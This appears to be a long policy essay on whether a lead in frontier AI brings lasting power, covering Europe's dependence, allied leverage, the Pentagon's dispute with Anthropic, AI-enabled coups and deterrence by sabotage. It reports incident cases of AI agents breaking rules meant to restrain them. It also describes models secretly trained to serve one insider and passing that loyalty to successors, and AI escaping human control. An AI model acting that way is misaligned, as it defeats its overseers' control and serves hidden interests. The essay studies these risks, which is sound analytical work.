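Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that Europe was unprepared for AGI. They found that officials had a limited grasp of progress in frontier AI, that Europe struggled to keep talented researchers, and that its national and EU policies did not fit together. They argue that on this course Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. They want the European Commission to order a preparedness report like Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. This is a modest response to the severe problems they describe, and a year later Europe still had to negotiate access to each AI model separately.

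The most pessimistic forecast is that Europe and other allies will remain dependent. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) expect the United States and China to control the future of AI, partly because the two countries employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has since explained that he expects the gap to grow because better models speed up research, and because followers will have less to distil if companies release fewer of their best models.

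Leicht concedes that a lead of a few months matters little when products take years to reach the market. If an American company finds a new material three months before a European company, and both need 24 months to start production, the European company can still compete. The lead matters more if AI also shortens testing and manufacturing, because the first company can then improve its product several times before the second starts production.

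In their joint paper, Leicht and Ball take the same view of the race to build frontier AI but advise middle powers to compete on adoption instead. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes the same case for Britain and Canada, with examples such as shipbuilding and farm work. This advice fits Ding's diffusion theory.

However, adoption also makes a cut-off more harmful, so the countries that follow Leicht and Ball's advice best will be the most exposed unless they secure durable access to imported models. A hospital system that has reorganised its work around an American model would suffer far more from another June order than one that uses AI only to draft letters. Leicht and Ball recognise this and list durable access as the first problem that middle powers have to solve.

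Bego expects a less one-sided world. Military spending, government support for domestic technology companies and fear of dependence are pushing more countries to build their own AI industries, and some are trying to create their own chokepoints. Japan, for example, subsidises its own cloud providers and now directs public research money towards technologies with both civilian and military uses. If investors lose confidence in expensive frontier models, cheaper ones could also take a larger share of the market. The AI market could become multipolar, though its rival systems would work together badly.

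The money involved is still small. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe together raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, according to an estimate Bego cites. That is less than 3 percent of the $285.9 billion of private American investment in AI that year. The forecast is plausible for drones and military software, where Ukraine has shown how much a country can do with cheap chips. But Bego leaves AGI out of the analysis and assumes fairly steady progress, so the forecast offers little guidance on what would happen if the best general model were far better than the tenth best.

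### What allies could withhold

Leicht proposes that middle powers bargain with whatever stays scarce when intelligence becomes abundant. This includes inputs to AI, such as chipmaking machines and memory, and the means of turning AI's ideas into products, such as factories and clinical trials. These should become more valuable as AI becomes more capable.

ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines is Europe's strongest source of leverage, but a Dutch export ban would work slowly. Machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep printing chips until they needed parts or repairs, and chips already in data centres would keep running. The United States could also retaliate by withholding the light source for these machines, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. The Netherlands has so far used the monopoly against China, at American urging, but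 not against the United States.

South Korean memory would run out sooner. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and every new chip needs more of it, so a ban could reduce chip production within months. But Micron, an American company, also makes this memory and could expand production. Japan is the main source of the light-sensitive coatings used to print advanced chips. When it restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found other suppliers and developed some substitutes at home. An embargo on the United States would probably have the same effect, with far more money spent on finding substitutes.

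Both countries also rely on American military protection, as does most of Europe. A government that threatened to stop chip supplies could expect American threats over troops, intelligence or tariffs in return. Allied leverage is therefore more useful for preventing a complete cut-off from American AI, which would justify that risk, than for winning better terms in ordinary disputes.

European manufacturers hold data on how real machines behave, which AI developers need to build models that can run factories. They can use this leverage only once, because a buyer that has trained a model on the data no longer needs the seller. The data are also scattered among thousands of companies, any of which can sell its records or accept a takeover by an American investor. Leicht therefore recommends stricter screening of foreign takeovers. Europe's advantage would end once American factories and robots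 had produced enough data of their own.

The EU's large market gives it some influence over companies that earn much of their revenue abroad. It can bar companies that break its rules from selling in Europe, and American companies would lobby Washington to avoid losing European customers. But a ban on American AI would hurt European users at once, and the threat of a ban becomes less believable as they come to depend on American AI. The EU also cannot require a company to keep supplying a model that the US government has forbidden it to export.

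Europe has little to offer in energy, since its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Canada, Norway and the Gulf states are better placed, because the supply of electricity is starting to limit the growth of American data centres. Capital is the weakest form of leverage, because American companies could replace even a very rich sovereign wealth fund with other investors.

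AI could itself weaken all this leverage by helping American engineers to replace foreign suppliers. Roughly,

replacement time = design time ÷ AI speed-up + time to build and test.

Suppose a rival to ASML would need ten years of design work and five years of building and testing. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 15 years to six. A hundredfold speed-up would only cut it to just over five. These durations are illustrative, but they show why physical work would limit the pace until robots could speed that up too. The table gives a rough judgement for each source of leverage.

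| Source of leverage | When a cut-off would hurt the United States | If AI speeds up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines | after a year or more | lasts as long as building and testing a rival machine takes |
| Korean memory, Japanese materials | within months | fades sooner, because other makers can expand |
| Industrial data | gradually | ends when American factories supply enough data |
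| Access to the EU market | at once, through lost revenue | shrinks if AI companies earn more at home |
| Sites with spare electricity | over several years | lasts until America builds enough power plants |
| Capital | hardly at all | already replaceable |

The value of these assets to allies also depends on American aims. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) contrasts a United States that treats AI as a weapon with one that treats it as a product like oil. A middle power needs only enough income to buy AI if it is treated like oil, but if it is treated as a weapon, the country must be hard to replace and trusted to protect the technology from spies and smugglers. American policy in 2026 contained some of both approaches, so allies would be unwise to prepare for only one.

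### Canada, Japan, India and the Gulf

The Gulf states have gone furthest in trading their assets for access to American AI. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. This is the clearest case of the United States gaining political influence by providing access to AI. The UAE could keep the buildings in a dispute, but the chips inside would be out of date within a few years, and the United States would control their replacements. Saudi Arabia plans to invest more than $100 billion on similar terms.

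Japan is less exposed than the Gulf because it makes things that chipmakers need, and its banks got Mythos before European banks did. It builds some of its own models and computing capacity as a fallback while staying within the American supply chain.

India concentrates on using AI. Its government supports Sarvam, which develops models for Indian languages, and wants AI in schools and health care. India has also kept workable relations with several powers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms. But it depends on foreign chips and capital, including money from the UAE for a supercomputer.

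Canada has cheap hydroelectric power and respected researchers, but its economy is smaller than Germany's and it could not finance a frontier developer alone. Its best prospects are to host data centres and to join a larger project. Australia may have a similar opportunity, because Anthropic is considering it as a second location for training its models.

These programmes reduce dependence less than their budgets suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the think tank CNAS in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that moves its data from an American cloud to a national data centre full of American chips has mostly replaced its dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on American chipmakers.

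### What each option costs and protects against

Middle powers have four main ways to protect themselves, and their costs differ by a factor of thousands.

| Option | Rough cost | Protects against | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own frontier models | $500 billion over four years | loss of access, a lasting lag | American retaliation, failure |
| Pooled computing centres, such as the EU's | €30 billion | loss of data centres abroad | loss of new chips and closed models |
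| Guaranteed access by contract | mostly sites, power and political concessions | a company serving other customers first | an order from the US government |
| Open-weight models on national hardware | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | a sudden cut-off | a lag of months, an end to new releases |

The first figure is Leicht's estimate for a joint project of several allied democracies, and he adds about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A developer needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and customers as well as for training, so the estimate is far higher than the $1 billion to $3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski cite as the projected cost of training one frontier model in late 2027. Leicht guesses that the project would need three million advanced chips. A cluster of 100,000 costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the chips and their data centres alone would cost $90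 billion to $150 billion.

The EU could afford to pay the whole bill, which would be about 0.6 percent of its output each year. The main obstacles are political. The United States could block chip sales or deny the project's engineers the American coding agents they now rely on. Allies could respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and Korean memory, but the Netherlands and South Korea would have to risk their relations with Washington for a project that might fail. Leicht himself thinks it probably will not happen.

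The EU's actual plans are much smaller. According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. That is a little over €4 billion each, about the price of the 100,000-chip centres in earlier versions of the plan. Seven centres of that size would hold 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. A single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. The gigafactories could run good models for European hospitals, companies and armies, so they would be more useful for adopting AI than for catching up with the frontier.

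They would not have helped with the June order either, because it applied to the models wherever they ran. Nor would a contract, because Anthropic was legally required to comply. Leicht still favours deals in which allies provide sites and electricity, and a company promises to release its models there whenever it releases them in America. A company with billions of dollars invested in allied data centres would have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions. This would help protect allies from careless policy, but would do little to stop a government determined to use access as pressure.

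Open-weight models are the cheapest form of insurance in the table, and the only one a middle power can get quickly and without partners. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million dollars, and a ministry that has stored the parameters can keep using the model whatever the American or Chinese government decides.

These models' lag matters most in cyber defence. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. It never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. A trusted defender with special access might, but allies struggled to get that access in 2026.

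The supply of new open-weight models is not secure either. China has proposed export controls that could cover future models, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese models. If Washington asked its allies to adopt the same limits, they could lose access to the new Chinese models they would use if the United States cut off American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the models' parameters and enough hardware to run them.

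The sensible course for most allies is to combine stored open-weight models with negotiated access, and to use their place in the chip supply chain to deter a complete cut-off. This would probably protect their economies from a short interruption. But if frontier models became much better than open ones, allies could not refuse an important American demand for long, because each month without access would do more economic damage than the last. They have the most bargaining power while the United States still needs foreign machines, memory and electricity to expand, so they are likely to get better terms in the next few years than they could after AI had helped to replace those suppliers.

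## Do governments control the companies that build frontier AI?

Washington's power to grant or refuse allies access to AI depends on its power over American companies. The fifth premise of the persistence argument is that governments control these companies, and that people control the AI. If either is false, a lead held by a company in San Francisco may add little to American power. In 2026 the US government showed it could block a company's models and shut the company out of military work. But it did not get Anthropic to supply AI on the Pentagon's terms, and it has little control over models that companies keep for themselves.

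### What companies have and what states have

The political analyst Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Segal applies the idea to AI companies, which could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weak state's access to their models in a dispute over taxes. These companies also understand their models better than regulators do, so a government may learn of a dangerous new ability too late to prepare for it.

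In 2022 Elon Musk limited what an army at war could do by refusing Ukraine's request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The Pentagon responded the next year by paying for Ukraine's service under its own contract, which gave American officials more influence over it.

The usual reply to Bremmer is that companies depend on things that states control. A data centre stands on a state's territory, takes electricity from a regulated grid and needs chips that customs officers can stop at the border. AI companies have no armies, and police can arrest their executives. They are also easier for states to control than the social networks Bremmer had in mind, because they cannot move a data centre abroad after spending billions of dollars on it.

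Both sides are right, but about different states. A frontier developer could probably defy a small country that has no data centres and few customers, but it could not defy the United States for long. A company's power over weak states may even strengthen the US government, if the government can tell the company how to use it.

Money is the companies' main advantage. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 87 times the $3.3 billion the federal government spent on non-defence AI research that fiscal year. The comparison overstates the gap in research, since private investment also pays for products and the federal figure excludes defence. But Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds nearly every country's military research budget.

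The US government paid for much of the early research on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, so it employed many of the experts and often owned the results. With frontier AI, it has to buy what it needs or use the law to get it, and the Pentagon tried both with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see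 how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous.

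On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

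Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. This threatened Anthropic much more than losing a contract worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet the American forces that began bombing Iran the next day were still using Claude to help choose targets.

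The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | the Pentagon's own procurement statute | the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | for the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
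| Effect | blocks the designation under that law and the wider boycott | lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work |
| Position in late November | still in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with models already running on military systems, but by August nobody disputed that the company lacked the access to do so. Despite its stated concern about tampering, the Pentagon had also continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic just after the ban.

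The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic's control over the design of its models, because a company without access to a deployed model still decides what its next model will refuse to do. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not treat open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

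Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will grant the rehearing, because the full court has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

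The Pentagon's supporters reasonably worry that an army cannot make plans that depend on a tool that may refuse an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former security officials think the punishment is more dangerous. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warn that any administration could use the ruling against a company it disliked, and that developers would stop adding safeguards.

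The Pentagon could address Thayer's concern by buying from another developer, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the ban. The government therefore has leverage over any one developer mostly because several are close to the frontier. If one company were a year ahead of the others, its refusal would hurt the Pentagon much more. Something like this happened on a small scale in August, when the government was discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic while fighting the company in court.

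### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

- The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers.
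- The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the argument more fully. A company that waits for permission because it fears punishment is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed other companies what could happen if they displeased the government. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, gave it only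 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. The administration allowed a general release on 8 July.

Critics on both left and right accept this description, including the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration finished the framework in August but has kept it secret, so companies cannot look up the standard their models have to meet. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers a security review reasonable but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger it, as it long did for encryption software.

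The system is weaker than a legal licence in one respect. Heath (2026) stresses in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. A new president could abandon it in a day, and a company that sued might win. The June letter also covered only foreigners' access, so a company able to check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

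The larger gap for the fifth premise is that the 30-day review applies only to models that a company plans to release. If a developer uses its best model only for its own research, there is no release date to count from. Anthropic accepted wider duties to get its models back. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But that agreement is private and binds only Anthropic. As companies' internal models get further ahead of their public ones, the government controls less of what the companies can do.

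### China's party-led model

China's government faces fewer obstacles to controlling AI companies. Segal describes a system in which the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, useful civilian technology passes quickly to the armed forces. A Chinese developer could not publicly refuse the army's terms and then win in court. Segal counts the stable relationship between the state and companies among China's advantages.

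This arrangement has been more stable for the Chinese Communist Party than for the companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's record share sale, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A long campaign against other technology companies followed and frightened investors, which is a serious problem for a government racing to build expensive AI.

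Official priorities can also slow research. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek lost months before returning to Nvidia chips for training. The government's desire for a domestic chip industry had conflicted with the company's aim of building the best model it could. Moonshot's reliance on rented foreign computing power similarly conflicts with the state's wish for independence.

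Party control makes the fifth premise more likely to hold for Chinese companies than for American ones, but it does little to ensure that the AI itself obeys. A company that cannot easily refuse an order may also find it harder to tell officials that a model is not ready.

### What public ownership would change

A government that owned the frontier developers could inspect their internal models and would not have to negotiate terms of use. But it would have to replace the money their investors provide. The $285.9 billion invested in 2025 was a little under 1 percent of American output. Washington could afford that, though Congress would have to approve the money every year. Many researchers might leave for other countries or for companies that remained private.

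The government could control frontier AI without taking over all the work of building it. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant for the American government in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. A similar AI project could leave companies in charge of research while the government owned the models and decided who could use them.

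In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project that includes allies. Governments and companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites, and members would get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate and secure than projects run by large companies or by one state. Joining would also strengthen Europe's position, because a member could claim a share in the models, while a customer can lose access through a single letter. How much Europe gained would depend on who controlled the sites. If all of them were in the United States, an American president could still lock the allies out.

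The proposal assumes that progress will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield considers training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, which almost no company could afford, but says that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the proposal. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which is one two-thousandth of Belfield's figure. If runs of this size can still produce frontier models, many companies could build them without joining, and governments would have to police far more data centres.

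A single project would also remove the competition that let the Pentagon replace Anthropic in a day. It would put the strongest models under one chain of command, so much would depend on the people at the top.

### How a small group could seize a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs many soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their work would remove this protection.

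A plot is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people stays secret with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, the probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Real conspirators choose people they trust, and many coups have succeeded, so the first figure is too low, but replacing people with AI systems would still make a plot easier to keep secret.

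Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or company head could deploy AI soldiers and officials that obey that one person, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
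- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use models that nobody else has to plan strategy, design weapons or break into networks.

The proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Each limits the control that any one group has over AI, so a government that wants complete obedience from AI has a reason to resist them.

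Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies need firm limits on their own use of AI, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could lead to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A company's limits can stop a president from misusing AI, but they leave the decision to unelected executives, who could misuse it themselves. Laws that bind both, enforced by courts, would be safer than trusting either. The courts did restrain the government in the Pentagon dispute in 2026, but Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, which is a long time if AI progress is fast.

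A coup of this kind needs a smaller lead than world domination does, because the plotters need an advantage only over their own country's institutions. Nuclear weapons deter foreign enemies, but they do not protect a country from its own commander or from a company whose software runs its army. Such a coup is still some way off, because AI cannot yet replace most soldiers and police, and there are few humanoid robots. Plotters using a secretly loyal model would need fewer robots if the armed forces already depended on that model.

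A coup need not change any country's share of world output or weapons, so it might barely show up in measures of national power. Other states would still notice, because alliances with the United States rest partly on the expectation that Congress, courts and voters will limit what a president does. A ruler without those limits could demand far more from countries that depend on American AI.

### If nobody controls the AI

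Even a state with full authority over its companies gains little from AI that does not obey. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has three dangers: a country could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Scholars know the first two from earlier arms races, but the third is new because atomic bombs have no aims of their own.

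Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes loss of control more likely. A developer can build AI faster by ignoring safety, so the least careful competitor may finish first, and more careful ones cut their testing to keep up. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to discuss the risks and for the two countries to share safety research. A state that won the race could rule over the others if it controlled its AI, but if the AI escaped control, it might rule over them all, including the winner.

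Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want the United States to race. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would allow America to slow down when development became dangerous and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the government wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

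The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence, since by definition people cannot conceive of what it would do. Rendall and colleagues correctly answer that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely, but that does not show how likely this danger is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such surveys record opinion. They also cite more direct evidence, incident reports from August 2026 in which AI agents broke rules meant to restrain them. Those agents did not take power from anyone, but they acted against the wishes of the organisations running them.

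Doubts about whether AI can be controlled could weaken the leading country even if no AI ever took power. If an American company does not trust its strongest model enough to release it, part of the American lead is AI the country cannot yet use. China could then gain more from a weaker model that its manufacturers and army trust than America does from a stronger one that stays in the laboratory. The US government might be tempted to deploy the stronger model anyway for fear of falling behind, but it would have to judge the danger largely from what the companies chose to tell it.

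## Would rivals attack, sabotage or bargain to stop a leader?

The balance of power can break before AI has made any state stronger. A government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may attack while it still has a chance, sabotage the rival's AI projects, or bargain for limits on the technology or a share in it. The five premises of the persistence argument do not cover this danger because they concern the power a lead actually brings, and other governments may act on the power they fear it will bring.

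### Why a declining state might fight now

A rising state cannot bind itself to restraint once it is stronger, which political scientists call the commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006 in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement nearly always exists that both would prefer to fighting. But the rising state can demand more later whatever it signs today, so the declining state may prefer to fight now. German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected Russia's army to outgrow theirs within about three years.

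Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so each would accept any division that gave it at least 40.

Now suppose that AI will soon raise one state's chance of winning to 85 percent. War would then be worth 75 to that state, so it would settle for nothing less, and the other would get at most 25. The declining state can get 40 by fighting today, so it fights. In general, it prefers war when

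shift in the odds × value of the prize > the two sides' combined cost of war.

Here the left side is 35 and the right side is 20. Concessions before the shift may not help. If a tenth of the prize's value comes before the shift and the rising state concedes all of it, the declining state still ends up with only about 33.

### Doubt about whether AI will shift power

The example assumes that everyone knows the shift is coming, but with AI nobody does. If the odds shift by 35 points with probability q and otherwise stay even, the expected shift is 35q points. War is worthwhile only if that exceeds 20 points, which requires q to be above 57 percent. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of AI transforming military power should therefore wait.

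Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to be more sceptical than that, because superintelligence is still only theoretical and sounds like science fiction. They think this scepticism makes preventive war less likely. The scepticism could disappear quickly if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Uncertainty can also cause wars. Nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, both expect to gain 60 from war, and no division of the prize can give both that much. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect if the victim entered a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised.

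Nuclear weapons make the losses from a war between the United States and China far larger than in the example. If each side lost 60, the combined loss would be 120, and no shift in the odds could justify war. But a blockade or an act of sabotage would cause much smaller losses, so a smaller expected shift might justify one. It would also achieve less, since a cyberattack that delays a rival by three months only postpones the shift in power.

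Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again to avoid being dominated.

### Taiwan's chip factories

A crisis over AI could easily begin in Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes the Nvidia processors that American AI companies use. It also makes chips for Chinese customers, though export controls keep them from getting the most powerful ones.

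According to an old argument, this dependence protects Taiwan. The factories would be unlikely to survive a war, and without them both the United States and China would run short of chips for phones, cars and much else. The journalist Craig Addison called this protection the "silicon shield".

American export controls have weakened the shield. Because China cannot buy the best chips, it would lose less AI computing power than the United States if the factories were destroyed. Chinese developers would still have Huawei's processors, while American companies would lose their main source of new ones. Both economies would suffer badly, but the AI gap between them could narrow.

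The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China may now be tempted to move against Taiwan because of its factories. He compares the American lead in AI to the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and thinks Beijing might want to act before that lead becomes dangerous. Following the scholar Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, without invading, and challenge the United States to resist. The United States is less able to resist because it used up so many munitions in the Iran war.

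Ferguson also doubts the traditional threats that, after a Chinese takeover, the United States would destroy TSMC's factories or ASML would stop servicing its machines there. The United States would be destroying the source of its own advantage in compute, and ASML, a Dutch company, would have to enforce American sanctions when transatlantic relations are poor.

His argument is stronger on what China could deny the United States than on what China could gain. TSMC's factories need Dutch parts, Japanese chemicals and the cooperation of thousands of engineers. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. Customs control would partly avoid this problem, because the factories could keep running while Beijing decided what they could import.

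China also has reasons to wait. Its navy and missile forces are growing quickly, so it may be gaining on the United States in its ability to fight a conventional war near Taiwan, even if it is falling behind in AI. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might fear that the United States will act before China finishes its arms build-up. Diplomacy may also look more promising than force. Donald Trump told Xi in November 2026 that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier presidents had used the same phrase, so this was not a concession, but it gave Beijing no new reason to hurry.

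Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories probably still deters an invasion, because no attacker could count on capturing them in working order. It does less to deter slow pressure, such as a claim to customs authority over the island. This deterrent will also weaken as TSMC makes more of its advanced chips in Arizona, because the United States would then lose less by abandoning Taiwan.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

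A worried state could also attack its rival's AI projects directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect the threat of such attacks to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

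"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state could begin covertly, for example by getting an insider to corrupt a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say MAIM describes a situation that may soon exist, and they deny that they are calling for attacks.

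MAIM would help preserve the balance of power if it worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only its opponent. MAIM would also ease the commitment problem, since a state confident that it can stop a rival later has less reason to attack now.

Critics doubt that a state would notice a bid for dominance in time. Satellite images can show a data centre but not the work inside. AI could begin to automate research in buildings that foreign spies have watched for years, and a data centre's size is a poor guide because some frontier models take little compute to train. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage, and on inspections in which AI examines secret material and reports only whether it shows a violation. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, which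 is a hard problem in itself.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but governments have no agreed test for telling an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. Suppose a government reviews its rival's projects every month, with an independent 5 percent chance each time of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. One proposed remedy is for governments to agree in advance which projects are destabilising and how they would respond to each. This would reduce misunderstandings about the rules, but a government with poor intelligence could still misjudge what its rival is building.

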